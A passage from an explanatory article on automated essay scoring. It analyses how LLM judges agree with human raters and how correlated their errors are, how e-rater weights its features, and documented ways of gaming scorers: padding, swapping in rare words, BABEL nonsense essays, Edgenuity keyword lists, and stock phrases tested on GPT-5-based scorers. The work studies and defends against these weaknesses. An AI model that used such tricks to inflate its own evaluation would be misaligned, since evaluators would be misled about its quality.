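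Huynh and colleagues also changed the rubrics for separate traits, which originally had no examples. The edited version added three examples and more context about the task. The judges scored each trait in a separate call both before and after the edits. These are the results for the persuasive essays:

| Trait | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
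| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The edits improved GPT-4o's agreement on every trait, but only to about the level Llama reached without them. They lowered Llama's agreement on four traits and left it unchanged on the fifth. The same edits can therefore help one judge and hurt another, so a developer who changes models should test the prompt again. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the added context.

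The researchers planned these edits in advance, so the results don't directly test rubric revision in response to disagreements. ETS says that if human raters as a group confuse two neighbouring levels, the programme prepares new training essays that show the difference. A developer can likewise read the essays on which an AI judge and the human raters disagree most. If the judge or a human rater has made a mistake, the rubric may need no change. If the rubric's wording allows both scores, the developer can clarify it and test the new version on other essays.

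Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, is closer to training a person. Rangel and Davalos cite a 2026 study in which a version of Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 480 essays by learners of English, reached a kappa of 0.70. A prompt with a few examples is much easier to revise, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

Developers often use several AI judges in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far shared mistakes limit this benefit in a panel of nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, the models judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli counted a model's answer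 as an error if it differed from the most common human answer.

Kohli recorded each answer as 0 for correct or 1 for wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average correlation was 0.391. To see what this costs, suppose that k judges' errors have equal variance and every pair correlates at φ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one judge. With n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

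effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same average correlation give 1.95, so the last four add only 0.23. Adding more judges with that correlation would bring the total closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. On a second set of statement pairs, the majority vote scored 77.7% and the best single judge 84.2%. But a developer can only find out which judge is best by testing them all on human-labelled examples. More elaborate voting methods helped little, even when they used the correct answers to weight the judges.

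Errors by models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than errors by models from the same company, with average correlations of 0.39 and about 0.44. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

A second reading by a similar model is therefore weaker than it looks. Suppose two judges each get 30% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If the first judge is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is:

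0.30 + φ × (1 − 0.30)

If the two judges' errors are independent (φ = 0), the second judge disagrees with 70% of the first judge's mistakes, so a developer can send those cases to a person. That share falls to 43% when the correlation between their errors is 0.391, and to 28% when it is 0.60. The remaining mistakes look like confident agreement. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

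Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous statements. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and 36 of those came from the third of the pairs on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on samples of ten human answers per item. Effective votes measure how independent the errors are. Ten people who guessed at random would provide ten effective votes, so the estimate doesn't mean that people judged more accurately.

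The experiment tested classification, but Rangel and Davalos found a similar pattern in essay scoring. The typical model in their study missed the human score by two or more points on 9% of 1,000 essays. At least 12 of the 18 models made such an error on 36 of the essays. If the errors had been independent, there would have been practically no such essays. Most of the 36 had high human scores and the models scored them too low, so the models' shared tendency to avoid high scores explains part of the overlap.

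A developer can choose judges whose errors overlap less by comparing them on human-scored essays. In Kohli's test, the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, which makes that pair worth 1.72 independent votes, compared with 1.25 for Claude and Gemini. Even with a well-chosen pair, people should read a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree, to find mistakes that both judges make.

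## What automated essay scorers count

The word-count formula that Rangel and Davalos tested is a simple case of an old method. Since the 1960s, automated essay scorers have used features a computer can count to predict the score a human rater would give, which doesn't require analyzing the essay's meaning.

### Page's proxies

Ellis Page began the first automated essay scoring project, Project Essay Grade, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In a 1966 article, Page called a quality that interests the reader a "trin" (for "intrinsic") and a feature that a computer can measure in its place a "prox". Today, a trin would be called a construct and a prox a proxy.

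*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes Page's own example of diction. A computer could not tell whether a word was apt, but students with better diction probably use rarer words, so the proportion of words not on a list of common words might serve as a proxy.

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the method as it stood in 1967. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and a program measured 30 features of each essay. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with the teachers' judgments, the number of commas 0.34, essay length 0.32 and spelling errors −0.21. The features were then combined using multiple regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. The combined score had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' judgments.

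Page calculated the weights from 138 essays and tested them by grading 138 others, which four people also graded. He printed the correlations between each pair of the five judges under the title "Which One is the Computer?". All ten were between 0.44 and 0.61, and readers could not tell from the table which judge was the computer. But the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence would have left most of the 30 features unchanged.

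Page tested some critics' claim that a computer might grade mechanics but never originality. He had groups of eight English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits. The same 30 features predicted the ratings for creativity (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as those for mechanics (0.69), and Page concluded that creativity was no harder for the computer to grade. But a halo effect could produce the same result. If the teachers' overall impression of an essay influenced their creativity ratings, a formula that predicted general quality would predict those ratings too.

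Page still defended proxies almost 30 years later. Education Week (1995) quoted him as saying that they "do a good job". It also reported that a revived version of the program had learned its weights from 1,014 essays supplied by a testing company.

### How e-rater calculates a score

ETS has used its own scorer, e-rater, since 1999. The first version had more than 60 features and used different ones for different essay questions. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) describe a second version with only ten features, which they chose to match qualities that teachers would recognize.

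Four features measure errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammar errors, the software looks for pairs of neighbouring words that are much rarer in edited English than one would expect. The style checks look for faults such as heavy repetition. The software then converts each count into a rate:

error feature = log((errors + 1) / words in the essay)

The added 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It also gives a flawless 300-word essay a lower error rate than a flawless 150-word essay.

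Organization measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported main points, and a conclusion. A missing part lowers the score, but a fourth main point adds nothing. Development is the average length of these parts, so a paragraph that repeats itself counts as much as an equally long one that adds a second reason. Attali and Burstein tried to keep their features relatively independent of essay length. But Attali and another ETS researcher found in 2008, according to Perelman, that organization and development together tracked word count so closely that word count could replace them both.

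Two more features measure vocabulary, one by how rare the words are and the other by how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's words with those in earlier essays on the same question. One records which score level the essay's vocabulary most resembles, and the other measures how closely it resembles that of the best essays. On average, these two carried only 15% of the weight. Even when students had to criticize a flawed argument, the other eight features carried more than 70% of the weight.

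To combine the features, the software expresses each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average (z), multiplies it by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

score = m + s × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The constants m and s give the machine's scores the same average and spread as one human rater's. The weights can come from a regression that predicts human scores or from experts' judgment. The regressions generally gave organization and development the largest weights. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study which found that, compared with human raters, e-rater overvalued these two qualities, penalized language errors less and sometimes undervalued content.

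This invented example uses five features instead of ten, with m equal to 3.5 and s equal to 2. A pupil writes 300 words in plain language, with five errors. The pupil then adds 150 words of correct but empty sentences to the existing paragraphs and replaces some plain words with longer, rarer ones, such as "improve" with "ameliorate".

| Feature | Weight | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
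| Development | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Freedom from errors | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Rarity of words | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Length of words | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−0.20** | **0.30** |
| **Score** | | **3.1** | **4.1** |

The essay gains a full point, 0.8 from the padding and 0.2 from the rarer words, though its argument is no better. The pupil corrected no errors, but the error rate fell from 6/300 to 6/450 because the essay got longer.

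Attali and Burstein also found that one fixed set of weights predicted human scores about as well as weights fitted to each test, so agreement with raters is a poor guide to which weights are right. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) found that giving every feature equal weight kept e-rater's high reliability while significantly reducing the correlation between score and essay length. Two formulas can therefore look equally reliable even if one rewards length more.

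### The 2012 vendor comparison

Developers usually judged a scorer by whether it agreed with human raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The best-known test of this kind is a 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner. Nine companies and other developers ran their software on eight sets of essays from six American states. The ASAP collection, which later researchers used to test AI judges, came from these essays. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the software could produce scores similar to human ones. Shermis's university went further in a press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

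Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data don't support this. The main objection concerns the yardstick. Shermis and Hamner compared the human raters with each other, but they compared the machines with an official score that they derived from the human scores in different ways. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappas:

| Essay set | Official score | Two human raters | Median machine and official score |
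|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both raters combined | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, conventions | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of the two | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Both raters combined | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Both raters combined | 0.61 | 0.68 |

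In sets 3 to 6, the official score was the higher of the two human scores, so a machine could improve its agreement with the official score by rounding up whenever an essay fell between two levels. The human raters didn't know to do this.

Combining the two scores, as in sets 1, 7 and 8, also helps the machines, because it averages out some of the raters' random error. If the raters are equally good and their scores have a correlation of r, one can estimate how well a machine would match just one of them:

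correlation with one rater = correlation with both combined × √((1 + r) / 2)

The median machine's correlations on these three sets were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. The formula reduces them to about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63, compared with 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61 between human raters. The machines' lead nearly disappears, but they still do about as well as a second human rater.

Only set 2 allowed a direct comparison, because its official score was the first rater's. The second rater had a higher kappa than every machine on both of the set's scores. This is the fairest test in the study, but it covers a single writing task, so it can't show that human raters would outperform machines in general.

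Perelman also points out that, on most sets, the human raters agreed exactly with each other more often than the median machine matched the official score. This comparison is sometimes unfair to the machines. In set 1, human raters chose among six scores, while the machines chose among 11 because the official score ran from 2 to 12.

Another objection is that half the sets didn't measure writing. In sets 3 to 6, raters scored only whether pupils had understood a text. One question was about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers. Perelman thinks a program could do well on such a question by counting key phrases. Shermis and Hamner also reported no tests of statistical significance, and Shermis later told the press that the software companies had made this a condition of taking part.

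### Why agreement doesn't show resistance to gaming

Even a perfectly fair comparison would not have shown how the scorers handle essays written for a machine, because the pupils were writing for state tests scored by human readers and had little reason to write for a machine. In such essays, rare words are a sign of good writing partly because people who read a lot tend both to know more words and to write better. A pupil who memorizes a list of rare words can use them without writing any better. Perelman compares this to a house with a large library, whose owner is probably well read but could have bought the books by the foot.

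Agreement on honest essays therefore shows that a proxy correlates with quality when nobody is trying to exploit it. It provides little evidence about what happens when pupils raise the proxy on purpose, and a few such essays may hardly affect the average. Suppose a machine has a kappa of 0.75 with human raters on 1,000 essays, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.3. If the machine gives a 6 to one nonsense essay that deserves a 1, kappa falls only to about 0.74.

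Attali and Burstein agreed that matching human scores is not enough, because a scorer that only counts words can match them almost as well as another human does. They preferred to test whether scores carried over from one essay to another, using almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays on different questions. After correcting for random error, they found a correlation of 0.97 between e-rater's scores and human scores, and concluded that the two methods measured virtually the same construct.

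This evidence is stronger but has the same limit, because the correlation describes how pupils wrote at the time. Attali and Burstein mention an older study of 234 students in which a multiple-choice test of English, which required no writing, correlated with writing tasks at 0.90 after the same kind of correction. If schools relied on that test alone, students could practise choosing answers instead of writing essays, and the correlation might fall.

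This problem may also affect real tests. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that part of the reason might be coaching schools, where students memorize long passages that are grammatical and well structured but that human raters may mark down as slightly off topic. They had no direct proof that memorization caused the gap.

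Testing whether a scorer resists gaming requires essays that people wrote to exploit it. When Attali and Burstein described the second version of e-rater, they knew of only one published study that had done this. The software included separate checks that flagged suspicious essays and withheld a score, but such checks can catch only the tricks their designers thought of.

### The case for counting

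The strongest argument for these systems is that human scoring has serious faults. Human raters tire and their standards drift, while a machine applies the same formula to every essay. In Attali and Burstein's test with two essays per pupil, e-rater's scores had a reliability of 0.59, about the same as the average of two human raters (0.58). Machines are also much faster, which matters when so many essays need scoring. Zhang reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. For practice essays, where little depends on the score, pupils can get feedback on their grammar without waiting for a teacher.

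The second version of e-rater is also unusually open, since anyone can read which features it uses and argue about the weights. Nobody can inspect a human rater's judgment this way. But openness helps people exploit the formula too. Perelman and three students relied largely on ETS's published description to build BABEL, a program that writes nonsense essays.

Another defence is that the basic skills matter in themselves. According to Perelman, Deane argued in a 2013 paper that writers need vocabulary, accuracy and fluency before they can give their full attention to argument and audience. This is a good reason to include those skills in a writing score, but it doesn't justify making them the whole score, because a fluent writer may still argue badly. Scoring only those skills would be construct underrepresentation. In 2013, Zhang considered automated scoring not yet ready to be the only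 score in a test with serious consequences.

A human rater catches some of what the software misses. In the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, the final essay score combines e-rater's score with human ratings. When scores in such a system differ widely, another person rates the essay, so pure nonsense is unlikely to earn a high score. Smaller undeserved gains are harder to prevent. If a human rater gives the padded essay in the example a 3 and the machine gives it a 4, many programmes would treat the scores as agreeing. With equal weights, the pupil would get 3.5, half a point more than the human rater gave.

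## Nonsense essays and other attempts to fool essay scorers

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality that the score should measure. Researchers have tested how well automated scorers resist gaming by writing or altering essays to earn undeserved points. Most of these tests targeted e-rater, and several came from its owner, ETS.

### Experts try to trick e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts in writing, natural language processing and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The researchers then compared e-rater's scores with those of two human readers.

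It was easier to get an undeserved high score from the automated scorer e-rater than an undeserved low one. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) recount in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that essays could get high scores by repeating the same paragraphs. Varied sentence structure, linking phrases and sophisticated vocabulary also fooled e-rater.

This imbalance probably exists because a writer can raise a score just by supplying more of what the machine counts, while an unfairly low score requires an essay that people admire but that lacks the length and vocabulary of most good essays. Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address is one example. Perelman reports that Shermis, who led the 2012 vendor comparison, ran it through several early scorers and it received only 2s and 3s. But the speech doesn't answer an exam question, so a human rater who followed the rubric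 might not have given it a 6 either.

The 2001 study warned that using e-rater as the only scorer in an important exam could lead to errors. It also led to a change in later versions, which flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them directly to human raters, according to a summary with the same title by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014).

The study can't show how often candidates would succeed with such tricks, because its writers were experts trying to find weaknesses, although copying and pasting a paragraph takes no expertise.

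### Swapping in rarer words

Other researchers start with honest work, have software apply a trick to it, and compare the machine's scores before and after. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) used this method in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* to test a trick that a candidate might really try, memorizing a list of impressive synonyms to use in the exam. Their software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

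An essay's reported score can stay the same even when its raw score rises slightly. Suppose the machine's raw scores are spread evenly between whole numbers and it rounds them before reporting. If every essay gains 0.15 points, about 15% of them cross a rounding boundary and gain a full point, while the other 85% keep the same reported score. If e-rater's scores in this study were whole numbers, the result is consistent with a small advantage for every essay.

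Perelman's objection is that the dose was too low, since 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The way e-rater measures vocabulary makes this a serious objection. The label of one of its features, which Cahill and colleagues list, suggests that it uses the median rarity of the essay's words. A median hardly moves when a few values change. If software picks a share f of the words at random and makes all of them very rare, the new median is the word that used to stand at this point in the ranking from common to rare:

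position of the new median = 0.5 / (1 − f)

Replacing 5% of the words moves the median from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and replacing 30% moves it to the 71st. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a few rare words achieves little, but it doesn't show what adding many would do.

### Measuring score lift

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to measure how easily a scorer can be gamed. They tried it on three open-source short-answer scoring programs that had done best in a public competition. The tricks were making the answer longer, adding words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary.

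An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues' *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (2019), describes what appears to be the same experiment. It calls the measure "score lift":

score lift = average score after the trick − average score before it

For example, suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2. After the software adds 15 words from the question to each answer, they score 1, 2 and 2. The average rises from 1 to 1.67, a lift of 0.67 points.

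The software repeated each answer zero, one or two times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added 0 to 30 academic words in six different amounts. These settings give 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of every answer, including the original. For each of ten questions, the researchers looked for the combination that raised scores the most.

The tricks raised one of the three programs' scores by more than a point on four of the ten questions. Repeating answers two extra times raised that program's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so most of the gain must have come from other tricks or from combining them. The other two programs were less sensitive to repetition, but all three gave some credit for words copied from the question.

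According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman concluded that a scorer's design and settings aren't enough to tell how vulnerable it is to being fooled, so it has to be tested.

Score lift can overstate or understate the problem. Picking the best of 54 versions after seeing the scores gives a worst case, since a pupil wouldn't see the scores. Lift can be too low a measure because the trick may make the answer worse. Suppose an answer deserves a 2, but a human reader would give it only a 1 if the pupil pasted it in three times. A machine that still gives it a 2 shows no lift, even though its score is a point too high. Powers and colleagues avoided this problem by having people score the trick essays too.

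### BABEL

The tricks tested by software started with answers that made sense. BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language), which Perelman built with three undergraduates in 2014, generates essays that make no sense at all. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that supporters of automated scoring used to answer criticism by saying that expert writers could fool the machines but students couldn't. To test this, the team wanted a writer less intelligent than any student, so they used a computer program.

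The user types one to three keywords, and BABEL assembles an essay from a grammar, meaning a set of sentence frames with empty slots and lists of words to fill them. The team has not described the program in detail, but Cahill and colleagues trace it to the Dada Engine, an older tool for generating random text from such grammars.

In one frame from the published samples, the writer claims to have learned in a class that the topic is the most fundamental [noun] of humanity. BABEL fills in the class, the topic and the noun. An essay about theatre used this frame twice, once producing "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". The sentence is meaningless, but it has an orderly structure, stays on the topic and contains a rare word, all of which e-rater counts. The essay received a 6, the highest possible score.

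Perelman points out that e-rater also overlooks glaring grammatical mistakes in BABEL's essays, especially with articles and prepositions. Research he cites found that Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, caught only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

The team met once a week and had a working program after four weeks. The program's essays received high scores from all four scorers the team could access. These were e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric), and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online-course provider edX. The team could not test the education company Pearson's scorer. A Pearson executive had already refused a journalist's request to give Perelman access, saying that Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work.

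The detailed results are for e-rater. Perelman paid to use an ETS practice website for the GRE, where each test had two essays, one arguing for a position and one criticizing someone else's argument. He submitted BABEL essays and received 38 scores, 19 for each task. Sixteen essays received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4.

BABEL normally writes about 500 words. To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Grouping his published results by length shows what this achieved:

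| Length of essay | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 621–946 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 955–998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

Fourteen of the sixteen top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. None of these essays contained any ideas, so their extra words can't have earned credit for better content, as they might in honest essays. The evidence is limited because only five essays were short and Perelman didn't choose the lengths at random. Length stopped helping at the word limit. One essay of 1,071 words received a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

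### What BABEL can and can't show about students

BABEL proves that a meaningless essay can get a top score from e-rater alone. It is weaker evidence that a student could write such an essay during the test. According to Perelman, GRE candidates had 30 minutes for each essay. Writing 950 words in that time would mean typing about 32 words a minute without stopping, while recalling rare words and spelling them correctly.

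Measurement Inc., which sells automated scoring, argues that a student would need to be a sophisticated writer to produce an essay with complex sentences but false content. The BABEL program is a partial counterexample, because its essays score well even though it understands nothing. But a program has a large vocabulary and doesn't get tired. A student could reproduce its output in an exam without having much to say, but would need an impressive memory.

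In the real exam, a human rater would also score the essay. Under the 2020 GRE rules, which Perelman quotes, e-rater's score counted only if it closely agreed with the human rater's, so its 6 for a BABEL essay would almost certainly not count.

Outside researchers have had trouble running more tests of this kind. According to Perelman, ETS once gave him access to e-rater but later demanded the right to review any publication and have references to its product or organisation removed. ETS denied that this was censorship. Either way, companies that control access to a scorer can influence which weaknesses become public.

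### ETS builds a detector

Cahill and two colleagues tried to stop e-rater from giving BABEL essays real scores. Two of the three worked at ETS. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions, covering five writing tasks from three important exams: a graduate admissions test, a test for people entering teacher training and a test of English. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5, and none set off its existing warnings.

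The researchers then compared BABEL essays with honest ones that had similar e-rater scores. For each feature, they measured how far apart the two groups' values were using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if their values don't overlap.

| Feature | Range across the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
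| Mechanics, such as spelling | 0.21–0.37 |

So e-rater was already measuring how strange these essays were, but its formula could not use that information. In a weighted sum, a vocabulary far rarer than any real candidate's counts as excellent rather than suspicious.

A detector can use the same measurements to identify nonsense essays. Cahill and colleagues used 165,070 essays to train a random forest, a program in which many decision trees each vote on whether an essay came from BABEL. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set, slightly more than half of which came from BABEL.

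Next they ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it would flag an honest writer's essay. The paper's summary gives 76 flagged essays, but that figure covers only one of the five tasks. The full breakdown adds up to 90, or about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had judged 58 of these unscorable and given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2. In an important exam, a flag sends the essay to another human rater, so a false alarm does little harm.

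The paper reproduces one of the flagged essays, which is full of spelling mistakes but also has "perusing" where one would expect "reading", and calls predators "characteristic" where one would expect "natural". It looks as if someone had replaced ordinary words with synonyms from a list, much as Bejar and colleagues' software did. If so, the detector may have flagged a real attempt to fool the scorer, although one odd essay can't establish that.

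The researchers also tried a more general test, using software to measure the lack of connection between words that makes BABEL's essays nonsense. The software represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and averages the similarity between every pair of content words in an essay. Across the five tasks, BABEL essays averaged 0.09 to 0.10 and honest essays 0.10 to 0.14. The two groups hardly overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.60) on the fifth, where candidates summarized two sources.

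This test has a gap too, because it averages over all pairs of words regardless of their order. Shuffling all the words in an honest essay wouldn't change its value.

### Perelman's reply

In a 2020 article, Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. But candidates can copy its methods by padding their essays and memorizing long, rare words. Perelman expects the detector to miss such essays and e-rater to still reward them.

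The ETS data support the second part of this argument. The 2016 version of e-rater had new features for coherence and grammar, and it gave BABEL essays lower scores on several tasks. But by Perelman's reading of the results, about 75% of the nonsense essays for the teaching exam still got a 5, as did nearly all of those for the two-source summary task. Cahill and colleagues themselves call the new scores "much higher than deserved". Perelman adds that these essays would probably have scored even higher at twice the length, as his own had.

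Cahill and colleagues are right on the narrower question, since their detector recognizes BABEL's output and almost never flags an acceptable essay by a real candidate. They claim little more than that. They call BABEL an extreme case and expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify. They also say that better measures of writing may matter more than catching each new trick.

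Perelman is right that a detector doesn't change the scoring formula. It decides which essays e-rater should not score, and every other essay still gains from longer paragraphs and rarer words. But his prediction that the detector would miss students who use BABEL's methods is untested, as is the size of the advantage they would get. He also concludes that ETS should immediately stop using e-rater for its English and teaching exams. BABEL is not enough to support this, because where human raters score the same essays, the harm depends on how often both the raters and e-rater miss moderate padding.

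The experiments so far cover only small changes and complete nonsense: Bejar and colleagues changed at most 5% of an honest essay, and BABEL's essays are nonsense from beginning to end. A better test would add increasing amounts of padding and misplaced vocabulary to honest essays and have e-rater, the detector and human raters judge every version. That would show how much a candidate could gain before anyone noticed.

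### Keyword lists in Edgenuity

In 2020, some American pupils found that they could score points without writing sentences, because Edgenuity, an online teaching platform in more than 20,000 schools, scored some short answers by looking for keywords. The main account is Monica Chin's article for The Verge, which Low (2020) reposted in *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade*.

Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment. The grade appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother Dana, a history professor, realized no teacher could have read them. She looked at the model answers the platform revealed afterwards and guessed that it was searching for particular words. From then on, Lazare wrote two sentences for each short answer, added a string of words that seemed relevant, and began to get full marks on every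 assignment.

Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) prints one of the answers, to a question about how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. The answer starts with two sentences explaining that the city lay between two seas and between Europe and Asia Minor, which made it a centre of trade. It ends with the list "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". The two sentences are a reasonable answer without the list, so this example is better evidence that the software tolerated a keyword list than that nonsense could earn full marks.

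Two other pupils, from different high schools, said they often pasted the question into the answer box, and one of them received full credit nearly every time. Six years earlier, Higgins and Heilman had tested the same trick of copying words from the question. Another pupil submitted batches of related words when he didn't know the answer, and said this worked more often than not. A fourth found lists of keywords online and put three of them in each answer, to avoid a suspiciously perfect score.

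Edgenuity's help pages explain why this worked. According to the passage quoted in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, an answer to certain questions earned 0% if it contained none of the keywords and 100% if it contained at least one. On other questions, the score depended on how many keywords the answer contained.

Under the first rule, guessing is very effective because wrong words cost nothing. Suppose each word that a pupil tries has a 10% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n words matches is:

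1 − 0.9ⁿ

Ten words give a 65% chance of full marks, and twenty give 88%. An honest pupil can also fail under this rule, because a correct answer in different words gets no marks.

The company didn't respond to The Verge. According to Curmudgucation, it told the public radio programme *Here & Now* that its algorithms were supposed to give teachers guidance on scores, not replace their grading. Teachers could review answers and change the grades, but most of the pupils Chin interviewed said they had never seen a teacher do so, although one had heard of others getting caught.

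These reports are strong evidence that a single keyword could earn full marks on some questions, but weak evidence for most of their other claims. The company's published rule confirms the keyword loophole, whether or not every pupil's story is accurate. How many pupils exploited it is unknown. Chin spoke to eight, some of them anonymous, and nobody seems to have submitted the same answers with and without keyword lists to measure the difference. Later articles, such as Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) and Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, add little independent confirmation because they mostly repeat The Verge.

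The software was also far simpler than e-rater, so its failure is weak evidence about scorers that measure grammar and organization. Still, a seventh-grader gamed it for real marks within days, though with help from a professor, which weakens the claim that only sophisticated writers can game a machine. The effect on pupils' final grades may have been modest. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of its course content.

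## Whether language-model scorers fall for the same tricks

Keyword lists worked on Edgenuity, and BABEL's essays on e-rater, because neither program checked whether the sentences made sense. Language-model scorers process meaning, at least to some extent, so some of the old tricks should no longer work. Researchers have tested this mostly with simple changes, such as repeating an answer or adding words from the question.

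### Repeating and padding answers

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, by Walsh and Ivan, reports the broadest test. It used an assessment of personal skills in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation. In one scenario, two friends who lead a group project clash over a strict schedule, and the student has to say how they could have planned better with the group. Good answers show collaboration, for example by suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. Spelling and style should not affect the score.

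In the scorer, language models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for features like collaboration, and a regression uses these features to predict the score from 1 to 5 that human raters would give. Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers of widely varying quality, altered them in several ways and scored every version with it.

| Added to the answer | Average length (words) | Average score | Change in standard deviations (d) |
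|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A sentence restating the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplicating the answer lowered its score, and restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing their scores. Only the stock phrase raised scores, by an average of 0.17 points. The phrase, a promise to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", is relevant to many of the questions but easy to memorize. It also made the scores less spread out (the standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02), which suggests that weak answers gained more than average.

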